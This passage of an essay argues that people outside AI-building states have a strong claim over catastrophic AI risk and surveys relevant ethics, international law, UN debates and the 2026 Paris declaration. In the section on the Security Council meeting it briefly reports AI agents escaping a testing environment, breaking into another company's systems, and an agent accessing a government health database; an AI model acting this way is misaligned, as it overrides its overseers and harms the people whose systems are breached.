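Almost everyone would agree that endangering others requires a justification. Even the *ex ante* contractualist, who would let one country risk everyone's lives to give its own citizens an extra year of life, reaches that conclusion by asking what each person abroad could reasonably reject.

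The second premise depends on the size of the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. The premise would still hold if the chance were 0.1%. Someone who is confident that the chance is below one in a billion can reject the premise, but at that level of risk Americans would have no grounds for complaint either.

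The third premise is more controversial, since most people think a government should put its own citizens first, which would give an American a stronger claim on Washington than a Peruvian has. But putting people first usually means helping them first. A father may buy shoes for his daughter before he buys any for the girl next door, but he may not drive faster past her house than past his own. Similarly, the United States may spend more on hospitals in Ohio than in Peru, but that doesn't entitle it to endanger Peruvians more readily than Ohioans.

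Even an equal claim for people abroad is demanding. The European Union's definition of systemic risk does not meet that standard, because it is tied to effects on the Union market. And if claims are equal and numbers matter at all, people outside the United States and China should get most of the weight, because they make up most of the world's population.

### What people abroad lack

The clearest disadvantage for people abroad is that they cannot vote in the building states, though even citizens' votes there give them only indirect control over AI development. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards. American voters do not elect OpenAI's board, but they do elect legislators who can overrule it. Peru's Congress, by contrast, can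 regulate little beyond what the company does in Peru, and the company could leave at little cost.

Larger markets such as the EU have more leverage, but its effect is disputed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites a critic, Leicht, who thinks that the domestic rules of fairly rich countries outside the United States and China never had more than a marginal effect on frontier development, and that trying to influence it this way is now counterproductive. If Leicht is right, regulating at home is a poor substitute for a vote in the country where the developer is based.

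People abroad may not get a smaller share of the gains. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, nearly all of them in Africa, so if AI helped to eradicate it, Africans would gain far more than Californians. But people abroad have no assurance that the gains will reach them. From 1996, new drug combinations made HIV a manageable illness in rich countries, but they cost over $10,000 a year. Most Africans with HIV had to wait until well into the 2000s for cheap generic versions, and millions died before then. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that AI companies take decisions that could affect all of humanity with little guarantee that they will share the benefits broadly. Citizens of a building state can at least vote to tax the companies and spend the money on themselves.

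Foreigners seeking damages can sometimes sue an American company in an American court, but the court may refuse to hear the case. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Victims sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York, but the judge ruled that the case should be heard in India. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each of the more than half a million people injured. The Bhopal victims knew which plant had poisoned them, but victims of an engineered pandemic might have to prove which AI model had helped to make the pathogen.

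Poor countries also have weaker hospitals, but people abroad aren't always less safe. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and had hardly any excess deaths over the next two years, while close to a million Americans died of Covid.

Neither legal damages nor hospitals would help anyone in an extinction, so in that case the stronger claim of people abroad has to rest on their lack of a vote and their uncertain gains. In a pandemic that kills one person in a hundred, all four disadvantages matter. This rough comparison shows how much they vary among four countries.

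| | Vote over leading developers | Assurance of gains | Tax or damages from the firms | Protection in a lesser catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Fairly good | Good | Fairly good |
| China | No | Up to the government | Tax, but doubtful lawsuits | Mixed |
| Norway | No | Good, partly through state investments | Little | Good |
| Malawi | No | Poor | Very little | Poor |

Exposed populations don't all have the same claim. Malawians have every disadvantage on the list, while Norwegians lack little except a vote in the building states. Chinese citizens live in a building state but have no more electoral power over its developers than Norwegians do.

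### Votes for everyone affected

Whether having less power gives someone a stronger complaint depends partly on who ought to have power. According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, defends a very broad version. The main alternative is to take existing political communities as given and ask only how they should govern themselves. Goodin rejects this alternative because it implies that campaigning for women's suffrage in the name of democracy would be a mistake. A community in which only one person in a thousand could vote would be as democratic as any other, provided that only the voters belonged to the "people".

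Who a vote affects depends on its outcome, which nobody knows in advance. Goodin would therefore give a vote to everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". Almost everyone is affected by something a large country might do, so the natural result is one worldwide electorate voting on everything. Goodin accepts that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable as long as people have limited sympathy for distant strangers.

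The broad wording matters for tail risks. If the principle covered only people whom a decision will probably affect, a company could impose a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction without consulting anyone, because its decision would probably affect nobody. Under Goodin's version, everyone deserves a say beforehand, because a government could also permit something so reckless that it would probably kill everyone.

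In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, a chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin suggests that people abroad could vote on another country's laws, but only on those that systematically affect them. Federal systems already divide authority by subject in much the same way. Neighbours used to have good reason to decide things together because they affected one another most often, most deeply, in the most ways and with the most certainty, but distance no longer limits those effects as it did. Goodin's proposal is more modest than a worldwide vote on everything, which is hard to justify because Peruvians, for example, have no business deciding Ohio's school budget. Under his proposal, they might still have a vote on the limit for AI risk.

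The all-affected principle gives people abroad a say, but not obviously a bigger say than citizens of the building states have. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if the right to take part rests on people's interests, it is far from clear that everyone's right should be equal. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that gives people more voting weight the more a decision affects them. This rule would make little difference for extinction. A typical Nigerian is about 18 and a typical American about 39, but Nigerians die younger, so both have between 40 and 50 years to lose. For lesser catastrophes, the rule would give more weight to people with worse hospitals.

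### Votes for everyone coerced

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, relies on a narrower idea, the *all-subjected principle*. Democrats believe that a state must justify its use of force to the people it uses force on, and must let them take part in deciding how to use it. Border guards use force on foreigners. Abizadeh therefore argues that the group entitled to a say does not naturally end at the border, and that a democracy owes foreigners a justification for its border controls, through institutions in which they can take part.

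It is doubtful whether exposing people to AI risk counts as coercion. Abizadeh objects to coercion because it always subjects one person to another's will, even if it leaves plenty of good options open. A border guard does this by forcing a migrant to turn back, but an AI company doesn't give Peruvians orders or threaten to punish them. A catastrophe would take away every option they have, but the company isn't trying to make them do anything.

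We could broaden the principle to count people as subjected whenever they are at someone else's mercy, as in the account of domination discussed earlier. It would then cover nearly everyone a decision could badly hurt, and would lose the narrowness that was its main attraction.

The principle would give people abroad a clearer claim to a say in a ban on superintelligence than in the risk from it. The proposed treaty to postpone superintelligence centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. If that coalition forced a laboratory in Brazil to stop training a model, it would be coercing Brazilians, and under Abizadeh's argument they would be entitled to take part in making the rule.

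### Consideration without a vote

Having a lot at stake doesn't always entitle someone to take part in a decision. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, gives the example of job candidates, who care a great deal about whom a selection committee appoints. Nobody thinks they should sit on the committee, and they can demand only that it consider them fairly. Miller thinks people abroad are usually in the same position when another country's decision affects them. He thinks they should sometimes also have a chance to put their case directly and, more rarely, join the decision-making body.

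Miller also thinks democracy works best among people who decide many things together over time. Someone who loses one vote can then win the next, and solidarity makes the majority reluctant to trample on the minority. A world electorate would have much less of this.

These are good reasons not to let the whole world vote on everything, but the selection committee is a poor model for AI risk. Candidates stay off the committee because each would favour their own appointment. People exposed to an AI catastrophe aren't competing for a prize that only one of them can win. The people most like candidates are the developers, who already help make the decision and may become extremely rich if it goes their way.

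When a government fails to give people the consideration it owes them, its citizens can vote it out but people abroad can't. So on Miller's view, which gives outsiders no general right to vote, they still have a greater need than citizens for some other check. The fifth premise, that people with less power over a risk have a stronger complaint about it, doesn't require everyone to have a vote.

### Who defines the risk

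A risk limit depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and very few people have helped define that. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the academic field that studies human extinction, which clusters around Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and gets much of its money from billionaires. The field's best-known definition of existential catastrophe, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A world where people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology would therefore be in the same category as a world emptied by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect most people would find this strange.

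Someone who accepts the definition will see a long halt to AI development as dangerous in itself, while someone who only wants people to stay alive may welcome one. Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve policies for reducing such risks, because those citizens will bear the risk. They argue that diverse groups make better judgements than small groups of similar experts, and that voters are unlikely to tolerate a danger that could kill them.

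Voters can be too reckless or too cautious, and Cremer and Kemp note that many people think they are too cautious about genetically modified crops and nuclear power. The bigger difficulty for people abroad is that voters protect themselves. Cremer and Kemp cite the finding that democracies prevent famines. But Britain was a democracy in 1943, when a famine killed two to three million people in Bengal, which Britain ruled and whose people had no vote in British elections. American voters might protect everyone from extinction because they would die too, but they have much less reason to prevent a disaster that mainly kills people in Bangladesh.

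Cremer and Kemp mostly describe a gap between experts and everyone else, and a farmer in Iowa is on the same side of it as a farmer in Malawi. Their argument therefore better supports the view that people abroad have an equal claim than the view that they have a stronger one.

### Citizens who never agreed

Many Americans don't seem to have agreed to the risk, since very few of those polled by the Future of Life Institute supported the current, unregulated development of AI. Chinese citizens can't vote against AI development. Children in both countries and people not yet born can't vote at all. If nearly everyone faces the risk without consent, perhaps people abroad have no special complaint.

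The objection shows that nationality is a crude guide to who lacks power. A Chinese villager may have as much to complain about as a Peruvian, and an eight-year-old in Ohio can't vote either, though her parents probably can. But a vote gives citizens some power even when they don't use it, because American politicians have to worry that voters will start to care about AI, as they came to care about strontium-90 in their children's teeth. Politicians have no such reason to worry about Peruvians, who can't vote in American elections.

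One vote among more than 150 million does almost nothing for the person who casts it. Americans get their protection from belonging to a group that politicians fear, so even those who don't vote have it.

### Shared danger and shared benefits

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, Peruvians would lose no more than Americans. The court that dismissed Linus Pauling's suit against nuclear tests reasoned in much the same way.

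People abroad can have a stronger claim without suffering a larger injury. Suppose a car is speeding along a cliff road with one person in the passenger seat and another locked in the boot. The passenger is getting a free trip to the beach and can reach the handbrake. Both will die if the car goes over, but the person in the boot has more to complain about.

The benefits are harder to dismiss. If AI cures cancer, the cure will probably reach Peru eventually, and cheap tutoring and medical advice may get there sooner. On Hansson's account of fair exchange, these benefits could justify some of the risk. If people with the least medical care gain the most, people abroad could even have a weaker claim than citizens of the building states on this point.

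A good enough guarantee of sharing the benefits would therefore remove one of the grounds for a stronger claim. No such guarantee exists, and it would have to cover prices and access as well as good intentions. It also wouldn't give people abroad a say in whether to take the risk, and the fact that they might like the result doesn't entitle the building states to impose the risk on them.

### Governments that profit from AI

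Some governments that might complain about the risk are helping to create it. They host data centres, buy AI systems for their ministries, or own shares in the companies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds have trillions of dollars of exposure to frontier AI. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians profit from much of the boom. A Norwegian minister who called frontier AI an intolerable imposition would face the same charge of double standards that Judge Gros made against Australia.

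The charge is partly fair, because a government that invests in a risky business for profit, on behalf of voters who could have stopped it, has a weaker complaint about the risk. It also has more power than it may admit, since shareholders can vote against directors and a country like Taiwan can withhold chips.

None of this weakens the claim of people whose governments own no part of the AI industry and supply nothing to it, as is true of most poor countries. Where an unelected ruler has bought a stake, the people may get none of the profits and have no say in the decision, in which case their claim is stronger than their government's.

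### The race

Restraint could increase the danger to the people it is supposed to protect. If either the United States or China stopped building more powerful models, the other might take the lead. If the country that continued was less careful, people in Peru would be worse off.

Suppose the first country to reach superintelligence determines the risk. A careful country would impose a 4% chance of catastrophe, and its careless rival a 10% chance. If the careful country stops, the rival goes ahead anyway with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody does. The risk after stopping is *q* × 10%, so stopping increases the risk only if *q* is more than 40%. But racing also tempts the careful country to cut corners. If that doubles its risk to 8%, stopping increases the risk only if *q* is more than 80%.

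Nobody knows the true numbers, and each country can claim to be the careful one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) traces talk of a race mainly to Washington, and argues that a country that races risks losing, provoking a nuclear conflict, or seeing the AI itself win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. This is plausible if they expect to lose control of what they build, since a country gains little from winning a race to build something that will destroy it.

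A joint limit would avoid much of the problem, but it may be hard to get. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would prefer a slower pace, but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. *Who Can Say No?* notes that an agreement among the leading laboratories wouldn't bind developers who publish their models for anyone to download.

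The race objection is a serious argument against making one careful developer stop alone, but a much weaker one against the claim of people abroad, because it is about what would keep them safe. If restraint by one country would raise the risk to Peruvians, they have a reason to oppose it, and someone could show them the evidence. The objection is not a reason for Americans and Chinese to settle that question for them.

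### Which remedies follow

The claim to information needs the least argument. A company can't justify a risk to people without telling them what it is, so the equal claim from the first three premises is enough to support publishing risk estimates and safety cases. These have to reach people abroad in a form their own experts can check. The sixth premise slightly limits what should be published, because instructions for making a pathogen would endanger the people entitled to know about the risk.

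Even Miller's modest standard of fair consideration supports giving people abroad a hearing, at least when so much is at stake. Their stronger claim adds a reason to make the hearing formal and to require an answer. Americans can already press their case through Congress and the courts, so a new procedure matters more to people who have neither. These steps needn't wait for a world electorate. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, observes that within countries, most people got the vote very late in the history of democracy. Limits on arbitrary rule came much earlier. In England, judges and Parliament restrained kings centuries before most adults could vote.

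The case for compensation and a guaranteed share of the gains depends on the parts of the fourth premise about money. These measures would help Malawians a lot but Norwegians rather little.

The case for a veto requires all six premises, and the sixth is the hardest to establish. If each person or each small country had a veto, a tiny minority could decide for everyone. A veto over American developers alone could put someone worse in the lead. The most defensible veto would belong to a large majority of exposed states and apply to every leading developer at once, wherever it was based.

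An international agreement could also end one country's control over everyone's safety. It could set a maximum risk of worldwide catastrophe and leave each country free to make any decision that stays below it. Miller points out that when a group's decisions affect outsiders, we can change which decisions the group may make instead of adding more people to it. Oxford's city council, for example, has no authority over health services, and nobody thinks this makes Oxford undemocratic. Peruvians would likewise need a say only in the agreement, not in American elections.

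## What exposed states can demand now in law and at the United Nations

No international agreement limits the risk from frontier AI, so exposed states have to rely on older law and on whatever they can win at the United Nations. Many have started to raise the subject there. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations mentioned it.

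### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle. Its best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, bars states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They argue that the principle has spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies, and is now a general principle of law.

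The argument then combines precaution with the right to life. Governments must protect people's lives as well as refrain from taking them, and precaution helps determine when that duty begins. If the argument works, a government must act against a grave threat even while scientists disagree about whether it is real.

The right to life also affects companies indirectly. Human rights treaties bind governments rather than companies such as OpenAI, but a government must supervise dangerous private activities. The European Court of Human Rights expects governments to have rules on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of these activities. It developed this standard in cases about hazards close to people's homes, such as a rubbish tip and a reservoir.

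In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), the German lawyer Silja Vöneky treats human rights as a basis for the legitimate governance of such risks. An exposed state could use that idea in a speech at the UN even if no court would hear its case. But human rights law also protects scientific research and people's access to its benefits, so AI companies can appeal to it too.

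### Whether precaution is law

Small island states were using the precautionary principle before most scientists agreed that people were warming the planet. In 1991 Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, told climate negotiators that his allies could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." His argument also supports applying the principle to the risk of extinction from AI, since waiting for conclusive proof of that risk could be fatal.

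It is less clear that the precautionary principle binds anyone outside environmental law. Druzin and colleagues cite authorities against their own position. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011 judges at the law of the sea tribunal saw only a "trend" towards it becoming customary law. Some scholars think the principle still applies only to the environment.

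Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires a state to act or only allows it to. Even the weaker reading could help a state defend a ban. If Kenya banned an American model and the United States brought a trade complaint, Kenya could rely on respected scientists even if they were in the minority, as trade judges allowed in a dispute over asbestos. But the ban wouldn't protect Kenyans from harm caused by a model running in Virginia.

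The strongest reading of the precautionary principle would make developers prove that their systems are safe. Judge Christopher Weeramantry defended shifting the burden of proof in this way in 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear tests. He pointed out that the state creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. This is at least as true of AI. Druzin and colleagues want governments to keep AI products off the market until their developers understand the possible harm. But the International Court of Justice held in its 2010 judgment on a pulp mill that a precautionary approach does not in itself reverse the burden of proof.

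An exposed state could avoid much of this dispute by relying on the no-harm rule, which already requires care once there are plausible indications of a risk. The United States would answer that the Court's 2025 opinion concerned the climate. The exposed state could then cite the 1949 judgment against Albania, which concerned mines, not pollution. Nobody knows which side would win, but this seems safer than trying to persuade judges to recognise a new general principle.

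### Duties to people abroad

Druzin and colleagues think a state's duty to protect life clearly extends to people abroad endangered by activities on its territory. They rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about environmental damage. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, takes a similar view.

But the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend jurisdiction in this way in the Portuguese climate case, and the International Court of Justice left the question open. The United States has long maintained that the treaty on civil and political rights doesn't apply outside its own territory. So this step in the argument is weaker than Druzin and colleagues acknowledge.

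Claims about future deaths have also been hard to win. Druzin and colleagues cite a case in which Torres Strait Islanders complained to the Human Rights Committee that Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas. The committee agreed to consider a threat 10 to 15 years away, which helps claims about AI risk. But most of its members found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. The islanders won on other grounds, including their right to enjoy their culture.

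In 1997 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown that its operation put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. A Peruvian who brought a complaint about AI would have to explain why her danger is more specific than theirs, even though she shares it with eight billion people.

### A risk without an agreed probability

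Druzin and colleagues put extinction from AI in the hardest category of risk, where scientists disagree about whether there is a threat. Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis conclude that governments shouldn't regulate to prevent it yet. They think that AI's benefits are certain, that the danger is speculative, and that regulators will know more later.

The reply to McGinnis's advice to wait draws on Cass Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle. Sunstein argues that a strong version of the principle is paralysing because regulation has dangers too, so the principle would forbid both acting and doing nothing. But he accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. Waiting for evidence makes little sense when the catastrophe is extinction.

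The European rulings that Druzin and colleagues cite put health and safety ahead of economic interests, but they don't settle how much to give up for safety. A cure for malaria is more than an economic interest, because people who would die without it also have a right to life.

The law must also require some minimum of evidence, or anyone could stop an experiment by imagining a disaster. If that minimum is low, the evidence on AI meets it fairly easily. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". After that statement, the United States would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

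A bigger difficulty is that the duty doesn't specify how much a government must reduce the risk. Suppose that licensing and testing would cut the chance of extinction from 3% to 2%, and that a two-year pause would cut it to 1%. The argument shows that a government must act, but not that it must choose the pause. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation for others to work out, and human rights courts usually give governments some freedom to choose their methods.

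Exposed states have better precedents for demanding information. In 2001 Ireland tried to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, across the Irish Sea. The law of the sea tribunal let the plant open, but held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and work out how to deal with them. The European Court of Human Rights likewise faulted Romania's government for failing to properly assess the danger from a gold mine and to inform the public.

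### Which court could hear the case

Druzin and colleagues favour human rights tribunals because it might be hard to find another international court with jurisdiction. These tribunals have little power over China and the United States, the two main states building AI. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States has ratified the covenant, but not the protocol that lets individuals file complaints. It also hasn't ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, so the Inter-American Court can't hear a Peruvian's case against the United States.

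The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights accepts petitions against the United States, but the United States regards its findings as non-binding. In 2006 the commission declined to take up a petition from Inuit people about American greenhouse gas emissions.

Another state could instead complain to the Human Rights Committee. When the United States ratified the treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, it agreed to let other states bring complaints against it if they have accepted the same procedure. Peru has, so it could allege that the United States is failing to protect Peruvians' lives from American AI companies. The United States would have to explain itself in writing within three months. The committee could then try to broker a settlement, but it couldn't order anything. States have left this procedure unused for decades, mostly because accusing another government is awkward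 and invites retaliation.

The International Court of Justice can issue binding judgments, but only against states that accept its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has none. Britain accepts the Court's jurisdiction over many disputes, but excludes those with current and former members of the Commonwealth. So Peru could perhaps sue Britain over Google DeepMind, but Kenya and Malawi could not, because they are Commonwealth members. Britain would no doubt reply that DeepMind's parent company is American.

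### Asking for an advisory opinion

Exposed states could avoid the problem of jurisdiction by having the General Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI. The Assembly can refer any legal question to the court, and no country can veto the request. In 1994 it voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The United States, Russia, Britain and France opposed the request.

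The most useful question would be what states must do to prevent companies on their territory from exposing people elsewhere to catastrophic AI risk. A clear answer would settle whether the no-harm rule covers AI and whether any state can complain of a breach. Asking it might also make developers' governments say publicly what level of risk they consider acceptable, since they would want to file arguments.

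States have two good reasons to hesitate before asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The judges might give a vague or unhelpful answer. In 1996 the court split seven to seven on the central question about nuclear weapons, and its president's casting vote decided that it could not say whether using them would be lawful if a state's survival were at stake. A state building AI might likewise claim that losing a race to a rival would threaten its survival. The process is also slow. The court's climate opinion came 28 months after the General Assembly requested it, and companies may release several generations of models in that time.

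In the autumn of 2026 exposed states made other demands. The two main declarations from those months, described below, contain no request for an opinion from the Court.

### Paying for harm that crosses borders

Most research on responsible AI is about preventing harm, and much less is about who pays afterwards. Tran (2026) tries to fill that gap for cross-border harm in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*. For example, if a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may be able to sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes them anything.

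Tran looks for solutions in other industries where accidents are rare and expensive. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Channelling directs all claims to one party, usually the operator of a nuclear plant, so that victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. Companies can also pay into a common fund, and governments can cover losses too big for insurers. These ideas would help the patients in Southeast Asia, who can't be expected to work out what went wrong inside a model.

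Government cover for AI companies is harder to defend than taxpayer-funded compensation for vaccine injuries. Vaccination protects everyone, and Tran doubts that all AI development offers the public a comparable benefit. Tran also thinks rivalry between states makes a binding agreement unlikely, and doesn't propose a specific institution.

Space law offers an encouraging precedent. Under a 1972 treaty that the United States, Russia and China have all joined, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage it does on the ground, even if the state took every precaution. The rule also covers launches by private companies. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed. An AI treaty on this model would let Malawi claim from the United States or China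 instead of suing a company in California. Malawi would find it harder to prove who was responsible than Canada did, because Canada could recover pieces of the satellite, while a pathogen carries nothing that identifies the AI model that helped to design it.

Compensation funds also have a limit. The American scheme for nuclear accidents could pay out roughly $16 billion, but if a catastrophe killed one person in a hundred, the compensation owed would be $80 trillion, about 5,000 times as much.

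Compulsory insurance might still reduce the risk beforehand. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 a year, a fair premium would be $80 billion a year, and companies would have a strong reason to make the catastrophe less likely. But insurers can't calculate a fair premium without a reliable probability.

### The call for control of frontier AI

Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission made the most prominent joint demand on 21 September 2026, in a text that Norway and Finland promoted and that other leaders can still join. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists three requests:

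1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with compulsory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

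The second request would help exposed populations most in the near term. Malawi can't train a team to test frontier models by next year, but it could use results from a team it trusts. Shared incident reports would also help countries that now learn about failures from newspapers, if at all.

An international institution could eventually do far more, but the signatories ask states only to "explore" one. The institution they describe could call a meeting when a company's model crosses a threshold, but the text gives that meeting no power to stop the company. The text also sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and does not provide for compensation.

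The original signatories included 20 countries, among them Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and Türkiye. These 20 have about 6% of the world's people, or about 9% if the European Commission's signature counts for the rest of the European Union. Kenya was the poorest large country among them, and no country in the World Bank's low-income group signed at the launch. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and Brazil didn't sign then either.

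### The Security Council meeting

Two days later, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the Council should discuss the subject because AI gives more people access to dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.

That week, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the research for all member states, had published a brief about AI agents acting against their developers' intentions. It described how agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into another company's systems. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

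In the Australian incident, investigators can connect a particular system to an intrusion. This gives an exposed state evidence comparable to the radioactive dust that Australia once collected from French nuclear tests. The incident isn't a catastrophe, and governments disagree about whether breaking into a state's computers is enough to violate its sovereignty. But it makes the cross-border danger easier to establish than forecasts alone do.

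ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both asked the world's governments for safeguards. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to check what frontier models can do. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and fast reporting of incidents. He also said companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. That is close to Weeramantry's rule on the burden of proof, and OpenAI could adopt it without waiting for the United Nations.

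The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the executives' warnings as an admission that governments can't leave safety to companies, and he agreed with them. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, said "none can contain" the danger "alone", as quoted in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He asked for a shared system for reporting incidents and for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

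The United States rejected new global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new international structure, and he offered allies and partners a share in the benefits. A year earlier, he had told the Council that his government would "totally reject" international efforts at centralised control, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

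Kratsios's offer came without a guarantee, so it falls short even of Hansson's fair exchange of risks, and it gives nobody abroad a say.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported international cooperation but defended each country's freedom to choose its own AI technology. He warned against cliques that force countries to take sides, and promoted open-source models. Freedom of choice helps countries that want to buy or adapt AI cheaply, but it doesn't protect them from the technology others choose. A dangerous open model could increase that risk, because its developer can't recall it.

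According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to set its own controls and international talks to be based on consensus among governments. Under a consensus rule, any state building AI could block a limit on itself.

The Security Council could, in theory, impose a limit on every country, since its decisions can bind all UN members. In 2004 it required them all to help keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But the United States and China can veto its resolutions, so the body with the most legal power over AI can use it only with their agreement. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons has a better chance there than a general risk limit, because the permanent members would give up less.

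The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Exposed states can ask to receive the same warnings.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, France brought governments and companies together to sign a declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies that signed include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Neither list includes Google, Meta, any Chinese developer, or the governments of the United States and China.

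The declaration's promises are more definite than those in the September call. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training. The signatories agree to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive ones, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. If companies keep these promises, experts in Nairobi will be able to compare models without having to request the findings from each developer.

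Other passages are weaker. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so in practice they may decide when testing meets that condition. They must comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise. For the largest signatories, the most important authority is the US government, which didn't sign, so someone in Sierra Leone would depend on its standards.

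The declaration mentions harm that crosses borders. In it, governments recognise a need for laws that make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, both to protect the people affected and to give companies legal certainty. Advocates of a liability treaty can cite this passage, but it creates no fund and no right to sue. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the whole text is too weak. That criticism is fair because nobody can enforce the text, though critics can at least point to the public promises if companies break them.

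### Since Paris

At another Security Council debate on new technology on 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and credible independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he also wanted AI companies to be held to account like the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Those industries need permission before they can put the public at risk, so this was, if taken literally, the most demanding proposal of the autumn.

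The table compares what the three sets of demands would give exposed populations if governments and companies carried them out.

| | September call | Paris declaration | Guterres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Shared reports of serious incidents | Known risks and non-sensitive test results | The same scientific evidence for every country |
| Testing | Trusted evaluation for every region | Independent testing where "appropriate" | Common methods to evaluate and verify risks |
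| A seat | Perhaps, in a new institution | None guaranteed | A voice in the UN's Global Dialogue |
| A limit | Meetings when AI crosses a threshold | National standards and shutdown mechanisms | Common baselines, not yet specified |
| Compensation | None | Clearer laws, but no fund | Accountability for companies, without details |

Information and testing come closest to real gains, and they also have the strongest legal support, as Ireland's dispute over Sellafield showed. None of the three texts specifies a maximum probability of catastrophe.

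### What poorer and smaller states asked for

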